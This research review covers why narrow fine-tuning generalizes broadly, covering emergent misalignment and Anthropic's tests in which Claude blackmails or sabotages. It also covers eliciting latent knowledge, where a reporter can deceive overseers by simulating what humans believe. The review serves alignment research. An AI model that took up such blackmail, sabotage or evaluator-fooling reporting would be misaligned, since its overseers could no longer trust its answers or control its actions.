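In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues also looked for the narrow solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter language model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, hoping that some schedule would produce a less harmful model. None of the 29 schedules gave clearly better behavior on other topics with an equal or lower error on the financial data. In most cases, the better a model had learned the bad financial advice, the more harmful it was on other topics.

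This search suggests that the preference for the general rule doesn't depend on a particular learning-rate schedule. But it used only one model and one dataset, and the schedules may all have led to much the same solution.

### Why the broad change can be cheaper

Suppose a developer wants a polite assistant to be rude to people who ask about finance. The assistant could learn to be rude to everyone, or to recognize questions about finance and be rude only then. The second rule is the first plus a condition. If simplicity depends on description length, the broad rule is simpler because it is shorter by the length of that condition.

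As with color and shape, more examples of the same kind won't favor the narrow rule, because both rules fit them equally well. Soligo and colleagues made training favor the narrow rule by penalizing the broad one wherever it changed the model's other answers.

The condition may be a small part of the explanation, however, because a language model can surely already recognize a question about finance. It has also learned from pretraining how hostile, careless and dishonest people write. Some researchers explain emergent misalignment as a shift toward such a persona. If the model already has a general way of producing harmful text, fine-tuning only has to make it more active. Soligo and colleagues measured how much an existing model must change to produce a behavior, which can differ greatly from how much it takes to build the same behavior from random parameters.

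Zhang and colleagues also recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before any harmful fine-tuning, and used it to predict how harmful the answers to those questions would be afterward. The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation. The starting model therefore already determined much of where the harm would spread, although the choice of fine-tuning data also mattered.

The "broad" solution affects some questions more than others. In one comparison, harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100 across questions. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment spreads more readily when the training and test prompts have a similar underlying structure. So fine-tuning may produce a solution between the two rules that covers many topics but depends on the form of the question.

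Measurements of the effect are also sensitive to superficial details. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples could undo the damage almost immediately, but most of this apparent recovery came from a difference in response length. Once the researchers equalized the lengths, models could again switch between misaligned and aligned behavior. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examined a disagreement about whether mixing harmless examples into the training data prevents the problem, and traced much of the disagreement to the length of the test prompts. These findings don't overturn the basic observation that the effects of narrow training can spread, but they make it hard to say how far the effects spread or how permanent they are.

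### Does good behavior spread as easily?

If general harmfulness is easier to learn than harmfulness about finance, general decency may also be easier to learn than decency in one kind of situation. Training on a few good examples would then be enough to produce a broadly aligned model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports experiments relevant to this possibility. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

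Their main tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind in 22% of cases. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, collected about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well, and trained it on those. They then tried several other datasets:

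| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The researchers got the responses with ethical reasoning by giving the model extra instructions about matters such as honesty and respect for rules, then deleted those instructions from the training data.

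The first dataset is most like fine-tuning on bad financial advice, since every example shows the desired behavior in one kind of situation. Training on it had a small effect even on very similar tests. Kutasov and colleagues also report that training on dilemmas close to the tests could reduce misbehavior in those tests without improving results on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training, though the two models also differ in other ways.

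Learning how to behave in a particular kind of test therefore seems to have been easier for the model than becoming better behaved in general, which is the reverse of emergent misalignment. One possible reason is that the model already behaved well in 78% of the dilemmas. Most of the good examples showed it doing what it would have done anyway, so a change of character would have corrected little error. When a safety-trained model is trained to give bad advice, by contrast, nearly every example conflicts with its usual behavior. This explanation is speculative, since nobody has measured the efficiency and stability of the two aligned solutions as Soligo and colleagues did for the misaligned ones.

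Ethical reasoning in the responses may help by making the narrow rule fit the data worse. Fine-tuning trains a model to predict every word of a response. A model that had only learned to avoid blackmail would get the final action right but would be poor at predicting a paragraph about why blackmail is wrong. In the crossover formula, the explanation increases the narrow rule's loss on every example.

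The advice data is stronger evidence that something general can carry over. In those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it, whereas in the tests the model has to act. Three million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas that closely resembled the tests, and the model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior in an older version of the automated audit. This result depended on the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the model misbehaved in 19% of the tests, even though the data had the same format.

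Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what pretraining taught it about how AI systems behave, including in science fiction. In one test, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was written to address blackmail.

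A model can learn what Claude is like without fully taking on that character. After training on documents about Claude, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A model could fit documents about Claude's honesty by learning only to describe Claude as honest, which is narrower than being honest.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) shows most directly that earlier training can determine which solution a model learns. Two models that first trained on documents about different principles, and then on identical examples of aligned behavior, could end up with different values. Since the examples were the same, the documents must have changed which values each model could most easily infer from them.

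Developers have not yet made broad generalization reliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This judgment, from people who study these models closely, came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. It suggests that the success with advice and stories is not yet typical of character training.

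*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the agents tried many methods and kept the ones that scored well on several safety benchmarks at once. Such a search can find training data that makes the broader solution easier to learn, provided that researchers can already measure the failure.

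## Whether honest answering is simpler than predicting human answers

Researchers cannot directly measure a model's honesty on questions that nobody knows how to answer. Optimists hope that a model trained on questions people can answer reliably will also answer harder ones honestly. The model has already learned many facts about the world to do its main task, so stating those facts may be the easiest way for it to answer.

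The model could instead learn to predict what a person would say. This gives the same answers as honesty on questions that people answer correctly, much as the color and shape rules agree on every blue triangle, but it repeats people's mistakes on questions they get wrong. Honest answering is the *intended policy*. An *instrumental policy* gives whatever answers earn a low training loss, and predicting human answers is one example. A model can follow such a policy without any long-term goal, so it need not be deceptively aligned.

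### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) compares the two policies using an imaginary vault. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, uses camera footage and a planned sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then carries out plans whose predicted videos look good to people.

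A plan could produce a good video by swapping the diamond for a fake or by tampering with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor would have to represent the tampering somewhere, but a person watching the video would see a safe diamond.

The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two reporters would do well:

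- The *direct translator* finds the internal variables that correspond to the human concept. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and checks whether that point lies inside the room.
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video and the planned actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

If a thief leaves a convincing fake, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". As long as people label every training case correctly, the two have the same loss.

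### Two advantages for the human simulator

Labelers make mistakes, such as taking a good fake for the real diamond. When the simulator can predict a mistake, it matches the label and the translator doesn't. The earlier crossover calculation applies with the roles reversed, because the more complex rule is now the dishonest one. If the translator is 1,000 bits simpler and labelers make a predictable mistake on one yes-or-no question in 1,000, the simulator gives the shorter total description of the labels after about 88,000 questions. With one mistake in a million, this takes about 47 million questions.

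Christiano and colleagues think this problem is manageable. They suggest penalizing an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative, training an AI critic to point out how a labeler might be wrong, and rechecking the examples that influence the reporter most. The labels can contain a few errors if training favors the translator strongly enough to outweigh them, as it did with Shah and colleagues' noisy linear feature.

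The simulator also has the advantage that the predictor may already contain most of what it needs, since a system that acts among people has to predict them. As with emergent misalignment, the relevant measure is how much the existing model has to change. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this possibility aside, because a reporter could also learn to model people from scratch, and preventing it from reusing the predictor's knowledge wouldn't stop that. For language models, though, reuse looks like the more immediate concern, since pretraining largely consists of predicting what people write. Experiments can test whether these models also contain an accessible representation of what is true.

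### Labels from someone who knows more

A red triangle distinguishes the color rule from the shape rule. The equivalent here would be a case that a person watching the video would get wrong, but the developers would then need someone else to label that case.

Correct labels could come from the person who did the tampering. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could discover, and a human operator exploits one of them. An observer who happens to think of only three others will find nothing wrong, but the operator can label the case correctly. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

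However, a reporter could simulate a more careful observer who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter would match the operator's labels but still fail if the AI later exploited a fact about transistors that no person understands. Christiano and colleagues then consider using AI assistants to extend what people understand. That gives reliable labels for more cases, but the same problem returns wherever the predictor's knowledge exceeds what people and their assistants can learn. They conclude that better data is not enough and that training also needs an inductive bias toward the translator.

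### Which reporter has the shorter description?

Developers can try to create such a bias by adding a penalty to the training objective:

total = (error on the questions) + λ · (complexity of the reporter)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, any positive λ favors the less complex one. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, is one common version.

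The translator may be simpler than the simulator because it only has to locate human concepts among the predictor's variables. The simulator needs the whole human model, including how the concepts relate to one another, how to draw inferences from them and how to read the video. The difference in complexity should be even larger for a reporter that answers a single question. To answer "Is the diamond in the room?", a translator needs only a few concepts, while a simulator still needs most of the human model to work out what a person would conclude.

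Predicting human answers may be simpler than answering honestly when the AI's model of the world is large. A simulator, which predicts human answers, stays the same length as the AI's model grows because its length depends on the human model. A translator, which answers honestly from the AI's model, can keep getting longer. Suppose the AI's model represents the world in terms of atoms or fields. To say how many people are in a room, the translator then needs a rule for picking out people from arrangements of atoms, and that rule may be longer than a description of how people ordinarily count each other.

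Christiano and colleagues make this more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules about their neighbors. In their version, people see only the number of live cells in each large block. They recognize objects by how these counts change, and know roughly how each object moves and what happens in collisions. The predictor tracks every cell. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator needs only the rules people use, and the length of those rules grows much more slowly.

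Invented numbers can illustrate where the ranking changes. Suppose people know 20 kinds of object, each a pattern of n cells. Storing the patterns at one bit per cell takes 20n bits. The human model takes 10,000 bits, plus 100 · log₂ n bits to store five numbers for each object, such as its size and speed.

| Cells per object | Direct translator | Human simulator | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 bits | 10,664 bits | Translator |
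| 500 | 10,000 bits | 10,897 bits | Translator |
| 1,000 | 20,000 bits | 10,997 bits | Simulator |
| 10,000 | 200,000 bits | 11,329 bits | Simulator |

The lengths cross at about 545 cells. If the predictor already contained a model of people, and the simulator needed only 1,000 bits to use it, the lengths would cross at 50 cells. As with color and shape, more training questions of the same kind would not change either figure.

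The translator is long in this example because the AI's concepts are far from human ones. The predictor can have a short description, since the rules of the Game of Life fit in a few lines. A much larger predictor might have a single variable for "diamond", because the concept is useful for prediction, and then the translator could be short. Christiano and colleagues accept that AI models may use mostly human concepts, but they reject a training strategy if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, regardless of how likely that case is. The counterexample therefore undermines a guarantee that honesty is simpler, but it doesn't show that honesty is usually more complex.

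They also suggest a way to shorten the translator. A person can pick out diamonds by a few facts, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, without listing the arrangements of particles that count as diamonds. A reporter could store a few such facts and search the predictor's variables for something that fits them. But "whatever people would call a diamond" fits the same facts, so the search could end up with the human simulator again.

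### Which reporter is faster?

A reporter with a short description can still take a long time to run. To answer even one question, the simulator has to work out what a person would infer from the whole video, while the translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed. Developers could therefore penalize computation time to favor the translator, but they would need a reporter whose running time can vary, which a standard feedforward network doesn't allow.

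At first, the same counterexample seems to apply. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to read a great many of them to answer almost any question, while the human model stays the same size. But the simulator's running time also depends on how hard the inference is. Suppose it has to try every combination of the yes-or-no facts that a video leaves open, at 100 steps per combination, while the translator reads each relevant variable once. The numbers are again invented:

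| Facts left open | Human simulator | Translator, 1 million variables | Translator, 1 billion variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 100,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
| 20 | about 100 million steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
| 30 | about 100 billion steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |

In this example, ten more open facts make up for a thousandfold increase in the size of the AI's model. This is why Christiano and colleagues say the counterexample to the speed penalty "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones. They could not rule out a training set on which the translator has a large enough speed advantage.

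Developers choose training questions that people can answer reliably, and those questions probably need little inference. Making the questions harder doesn't necessarily help. If the answer depends on decrypting a message, for example, the predictor probably can't decrypt it either, so the translator has no advantage. The useful questions are hard to answer from the video but easy for someone who knows what happened, such as the operator who tampered with the camera. A simulator could also save time with approximate inference, so a training set would have to make honesty faster than every such approximation.

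A related idea is to penalize the reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor may determine that a thief takes the diamond long before it computes the final video, so the translator could answer earlier than the simulator. But suppose a skilled thief tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the tampering succeeds, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, although it is still unclear whether the thief will take it. A reporter could answer sooner by stopping as soon as it is certain either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. If this ever saves time in training, the penalty can favor a dishonest reporter.

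Developers could also compare the reporter's answers across cases. Suppose two plans are nearly identical, but the tampering is visible in only one of the videos. A simulator would report tampering in that case and deny it in the other, which might make people suspicious. To look consistent, it would have to check other cases too, which takes time. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, but they think a well-chosen test might make cheating slower than honest translation.

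"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that if a powerful AI had to be used with little preparation, developers could train several reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. One reporter would be enough to detect the problem. This would work poorly if every reporter learned the same simple rule, as the models in Shah and colleagues' ensembles did. The differences in training would therefore have to change which rule is easiest to learn.

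### What the impossibility theorem rules out

These penalties are meant to break a tie. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove what can happen if nothing breaks it. They use *causal influence diagrams*, graphs whose arrows show how facts about the world, an agent's decisions and its reward affect one another. In one example, an AI reads a weather report that gives temperature, rainfall and wind speed, then answers a question about sunshine. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so the reward can depend only on what an evaluator concludes about it.

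Let Y be the fact in question and y the agent's answer. The theorem uses these definitions:

- An answer is *truthful* if Y = y.
- An answer is *honest* if y is the most probable value of Y according to the agent's own model of the world and what it has observed. That is, P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every alternative ŷ. An agent is honest only if all its answers are.
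- An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of conditions if it earns the highest possible expected reward under each of them.
- An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer that the evaluator would judge most likely. It generalizes the human simulator to evaluators that may not be human.

An honest answer can be false, but Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information. Rewarding true answers would therefore reward honesty in such an agent, provided the evaluator can tell which answers are true.

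The first negative result concerns an evaluator that makes learnable mistakes during training. Every robustly capable agent is then dishonest, because earning the highest reward requires repeating those mistakes. The result applies only to exactly optimal agents, so it doesn't cover a network that keeps a simple honest rule despite some training errors. An agent could also repeat the evaluator's mistakes in training but be honest elsewhere, and it would still count as dishonest because the definition requires only one dishonest answer.

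The main theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. Suppose an engineer correctly labels code as working or broken, but would miss the subtle bugs in code that someone wrote to fool reviewers. An agent could pursue either of two goals:

- Goal 1: give the answer that is most likely to be true.
- Goal 2: give the answer that the engineer would give.

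The same behavior is best for both goals in training, but the goals require different answers on the deceptive code. If the training strategy does not favor some robustly capable agents over others, it may therefore produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either one. The abstract states the result more broadly, as showing that no strategy that relies only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest agent. But the outcome depends on more than feedback. If a simplicity bias or a penalty on computation time reliably favored one of the two agents, the strategy would no longer be indifferent between them, and the theorem would not apply.

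The theorem refutes neither the optimists' argument nor the pessimists'. It also gives no probability for the bad outcome. A process that produced honest agents 999 times out of 1,000 would still count as one that may produce a simulator. However, optimists do need to establish that training favors honesty, because the definition of indifference depends on what developers know. A bias toward honesty that nobody had established might make models honest, but it couldn't give developers a guarantee.

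Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and prove that feedback can still fail to distinguish honest answering from simulating human answers. Translating the AI's concepts into human ones is trivial under this assumption, so the ambiguity doesn't come from the translator's length.

### A predictor that separates claims from facts

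*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor whose training target itself favors honest answers, so honesty need not depend on whatever bias training happens to have. The predictor would estimate the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed dataset. It is "disinterested" because training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, such as pleasing a user.

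The first step would be to use a program to convert most text in the dataset into records of who said what. If a Flat Earth website states that the Earth is accelerating upward, the dataset records that the website made the statement in a particular year. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations appear as facts. This removes the reward for repeating human mistakes, because the predictor can correctly predict that someone will make a false claim while giving the claim itself a low probability.

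The next step is to make the system include "x is true" among the possible explanations when a record reports that someone asserted x. Users can then ask for the probability of x separately from the probability that a person would assert x. The human simulator estimates the second probability, so the system would be dishonest only if it reported that estimate as the first.

What keeps "x is true" from coming to mean "people believe x"? Here the argument relies on a preference for simple explanations. Bengio and colleagues want training to approximate the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that result from starting with a prior and updating on the data. One prior they suggest favors causal models with short descriptions. If each extra bit halves a model's prior probability, then

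P(W | D) ∝ 2^(−L(W)) · P(D | W)

where W is a causal model, L(W) is its length in bits and D is the dataset. Taking logarithms gives the same tradeoff between length and fit as in the crossover formula. A single fact, such as that a compound is poisonous, can explain medical reports, laboratory results and warnings in many languages. A model without that fact would need a separate explanation for each. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a statement with a hidden second meaning would take extra bits to describe. If the hidden meaning took 30 bits, it would start out about a billion times less probable, and it would stay that way unless it explained the data better.

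This argument supports the optimists' second premise, that the honest solution is the simplest, more explicitly than an appeal to what seems natural. It also depends less on SGD's own preferences, since the prior is part of the target. But a widely shared belief can explain many statements as simply as a fact can. If everyone wrongly believes that a compound is poisonous, that belief accounts for all the warnings. Bengio and colleagues reply that facts usually cause beliefs and also have to fit measurements and other facts. This reply is convincing where the data include such evidence, but weaker for questions on which nearly all the evidence is human statements. On those questions, the predictor should be uncertain.

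They assume that factual explanations dominate, but say researchers should test this assumption. They also describe requirements for the system without giving a complete algorithm. Exact Bayesian updating is intractable for a problem of this size, so a trained network would only approximate the posterior, and SGD's inductive bias could affect which errors remain.

The paper's main safety theorem does not formally use the preference for short explanations. It groups predictors into bands with similar training loss and bounds the chance of getting a dangerous one:

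P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a predictor must underestimate the risk in 100 conversation turns with each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

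The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and one simple rule could produce all of them. A predictor that imitates a human evaluator's risk ratings could make all 10,000 mistakes if the evaluator would miss those dangers. If even one in a million predictors in some band did this, R would be at least one in a million. R also depends on how often random parameters produce each kind of predictor. They produce simple functions more often, so counting the possible combinations of errors may greatly underestimate R. A preference for simplicity can therefore affect the safety bound even though it isn't part of the theorem.

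Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic predictors of this kind. But their main theorem requires an indifferent training strategy, and the proposed prior is meant to prevent indifference. Bengio and colleagues still acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a network might hold information that it cannot express in the statements it uses as explanations. They suggest asking a trained system both whether a claim is true and whether someone asserted it, then checking that the answers differ when they should. This test could detect a human simulator only if it included claims that people generally believe but that the researchers know to be false.

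## Experiments on knowledge that networks hold but do not use or report

The vault example assumes that the predictor represents the theft somewhere, even when the reporter outputs that the diamond is safe. Experiments can test whether real networks hold information that their outputs don't show.

This section distinguishes presence, reliance and report. A feature is *present* in a network if a simple classifier, called a *probe*, can recover it from the network's activations, the numbers its hidden units produce for an input. The network *relies* on the feature if the feature affects its output. It *reports* the feature if it answers correctly when asked about it. A predictor could represent the theft and use it to predict the video, while its reporter gives the wrong answer. An image classifier could represent a truck and still label the image by the digit above it.

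Shah and colleagues measured reliance. Their finding that networks ignore complex features leaves open whether those features are present.

### Retraining the last layer

Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson studied this question in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their main example was Waterbirds, the dataset of birds on land or water backgrounds. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, and the rarer of these combinations has just 56. A network can therefore average 98% accuracy and still fail often on the rare combinations, so researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination the network handles worst.

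A network trained on images in which the background always matched the bird had a worst-group accuracy of 38%. When the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain gray, it reached 94%, nearly as good as a network trained on gray backgrounds. So it could recognize the birds, but the background often determined its predictions instead.

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers produce. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced this layer with a new one, fitted by logistic regression, and left the earlier layers unchanged. They fitted the new layer on held-out examples with equal numbers from every group, so the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

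| Task | Spurious feature | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mentions of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background really does help with most of the images.

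These networks had been pretrained on other images or text, which may have given them the useful features. The researchers therefore also trained networks from random parameters on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit in the top half and another digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle in the bottom half. Even when the top digit always predicted the label and the network's answers followed it completely, a probe could recover the lower digit or the clothing with high accuracy. For vehicles, which Shah and colleagues had also paired with digits, the probe's accuracy came close to the best possible only when the top digit failed to predict the label on at least 1% of the training images.

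So it is roughly true that networks don't rely on complex features, but they often still represent them. The claim that networks ignore complex features is most accurate when the simple feature predicts the label perfectly and the complex one is much harder to learn.

Retraining only the last layer does not always stop a network from relying on a shortcut. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, a standard ImageNet network classifies it by shape only 21% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81%.

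The result is encouraging for honesty because, if a model already represents what is true, it may need only a small change in how it uses that information to answer honestly. But the new last layer was trained on correctly labeled images in which the bird and background did not match, and correct labels are hard to get for questions that people answer wrongly.

### Searching for truth without labels

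*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that doesn't need such labels. CCS writes each yes-or-no question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", so that one text is true and the other is false. The researchers run a language model on both texts and record its activations. They then subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each one, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word.

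They then train a linear probe that gives each text a probability p of being true. For each question, the loss is

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

Neither term depends on the right answer. The first is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second keeps the probe from giving 0.5 every time, because it is zero only if one of the probabilities is zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

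Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the CCS probe's scale means "true", so the researchers used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

They also tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting the prompt with several questions and false answers. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA therefore represented right answers that it did not report, and CCS found them without labels.

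The method is supposed to work because truth has a consistency "that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no property of a question satisfies it. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and let

p(yes) = h(q), p(no) = 1 − h(q)

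The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The theorem shows that such a probe exists, but not that a linear probe can compute the property or that training would find the probe. As with color and shape, different solutions achieve the same loss, so which one training finds depends on the inductive bias.

### When another feature is more prominent

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which feature the probes find. In one experiment, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, was given movie reviews, and the probes were supposed to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The researchers added "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods on the reviews dropped to about 50%. The simpler methods separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and CCS did so perfectly from many,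 but not all, of its random starting points.

In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly positive or negative opinion from Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies. The methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. This looks like the human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only have detected whether the same word appeared twice.

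In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice correctly sorting texts by topic, except that she gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt never stated her opinion on the test question. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer about companies while doing well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly stayed accurate.

A probe trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answers, but these weren't the most prominent feature. The consistency requirement in CCS also seems to have contributed little, since CCS made much the same predictions as a method that only looks for the direction in which the paired activations differ most. On clean data that direction often correlates with truth, which would explain the good results of Burns and colleagues.

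More recent methods have the same weakness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested a range of probes and prompting methods on Llama 3.1 models. The task was to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2.

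The problem persisted when the researchers asked explicitly whether political statements were factually correct. Each statement had separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. For every method except one family of ensembles, the answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones.

Unsupervised methods can still do well when the desired concept stands out. Canavan and colleagues note that one method, which looks for labels that are logically consistent and easy for the model to predict from one another, has matched training on correct labels for small training sets. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows a limit of that method with a test designed to make it fail. The test used an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, but the model was asked only which of two poems was better. The method failed because the model had no reason to connect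 the sun with quality.

These results weaken the premise that the honest solution is the simplest. Truth is one of several features that a simple search can find, and what people believe or prefer can be easier to find. However, the experiments used probes fitted to a model that was already trained, so they don't directly show which rule a model would learn if developers trained it to answer questions.

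### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

In 2021, Christiano proposed a direct test of whether a model trained to answer honestly when its trainers can check the answers will also answer honestly when they can't. In the scenario, a language model has learned to predict both English and French text, but its trainers know only English. With a dictionary and a grammar book, they can check the model's answers about the grammar and literal meaning of French sentences, but they can't judge whether a sentence sounds angry or sad. In the experiment, bilingual speakers supply training answers only for grammar and literal meaning, then grade the model's answers about tone.

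This design separates honesty from ability because the model already uses tone to predict the next French word. A wrong answer about tone therefore likely reflects a failure to report what the model represents. The natural comparison is a model also trained on questions about tone.

Christiano guessed that training on two categories would not be enough for honesty to carry over to the third, tone. He thought it more promising to reward plausible answers about tone as well. Trainers could reject an answer that merely defines a word, even without knowing which tone is right. The remaining models would either tell the truth or make up convincing answers, and telling the truth everywhere might be the easier rule to learn. The test might be too favorable to honesty, however, because pretraining text contains many honest explanations of French and few convincing fake ones. Using a model that plays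 Go and answers questions about its games would avoid this problem.

Ordinary tests of whether training on easy questions helps with hard ones don't separate honesty from ability. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and trained models on one level at a time. Training helped less the further the test questions were from the training level, whether they were harder or easier. This is a reason not to assume that easy training data is enough, but a model may get a hard question wrong simply because it can't work out the answer.

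Probes trained on easy questions have had mixed results. Canavan and colleagues trained one on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. The probe scored an AUC of 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version. Any transfer from such a narrow task is surprising, and the difference between the models is a reason to hope that larger ones represent truth more generally. But on the political statements, this kind of probe also tracked political leaning more than accuracy.

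### Models trained to give wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created models whose answers are known to differ from what the models represent. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, training them to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. With Bob in the prompt, for example, a model trained on addition accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it labels "34 + 25 = 69" true.

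The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. During training, the right answer and the model's output were the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. On Bob's questions the two differed, much as the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers when a thief leaves a fake diamond.

The probes mostly tracked the right answer. A score of 0.53 corresponded to following Bob's mistakes, and 0.87 was the best a probe could do on Alice's hard questions. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between these two scores. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

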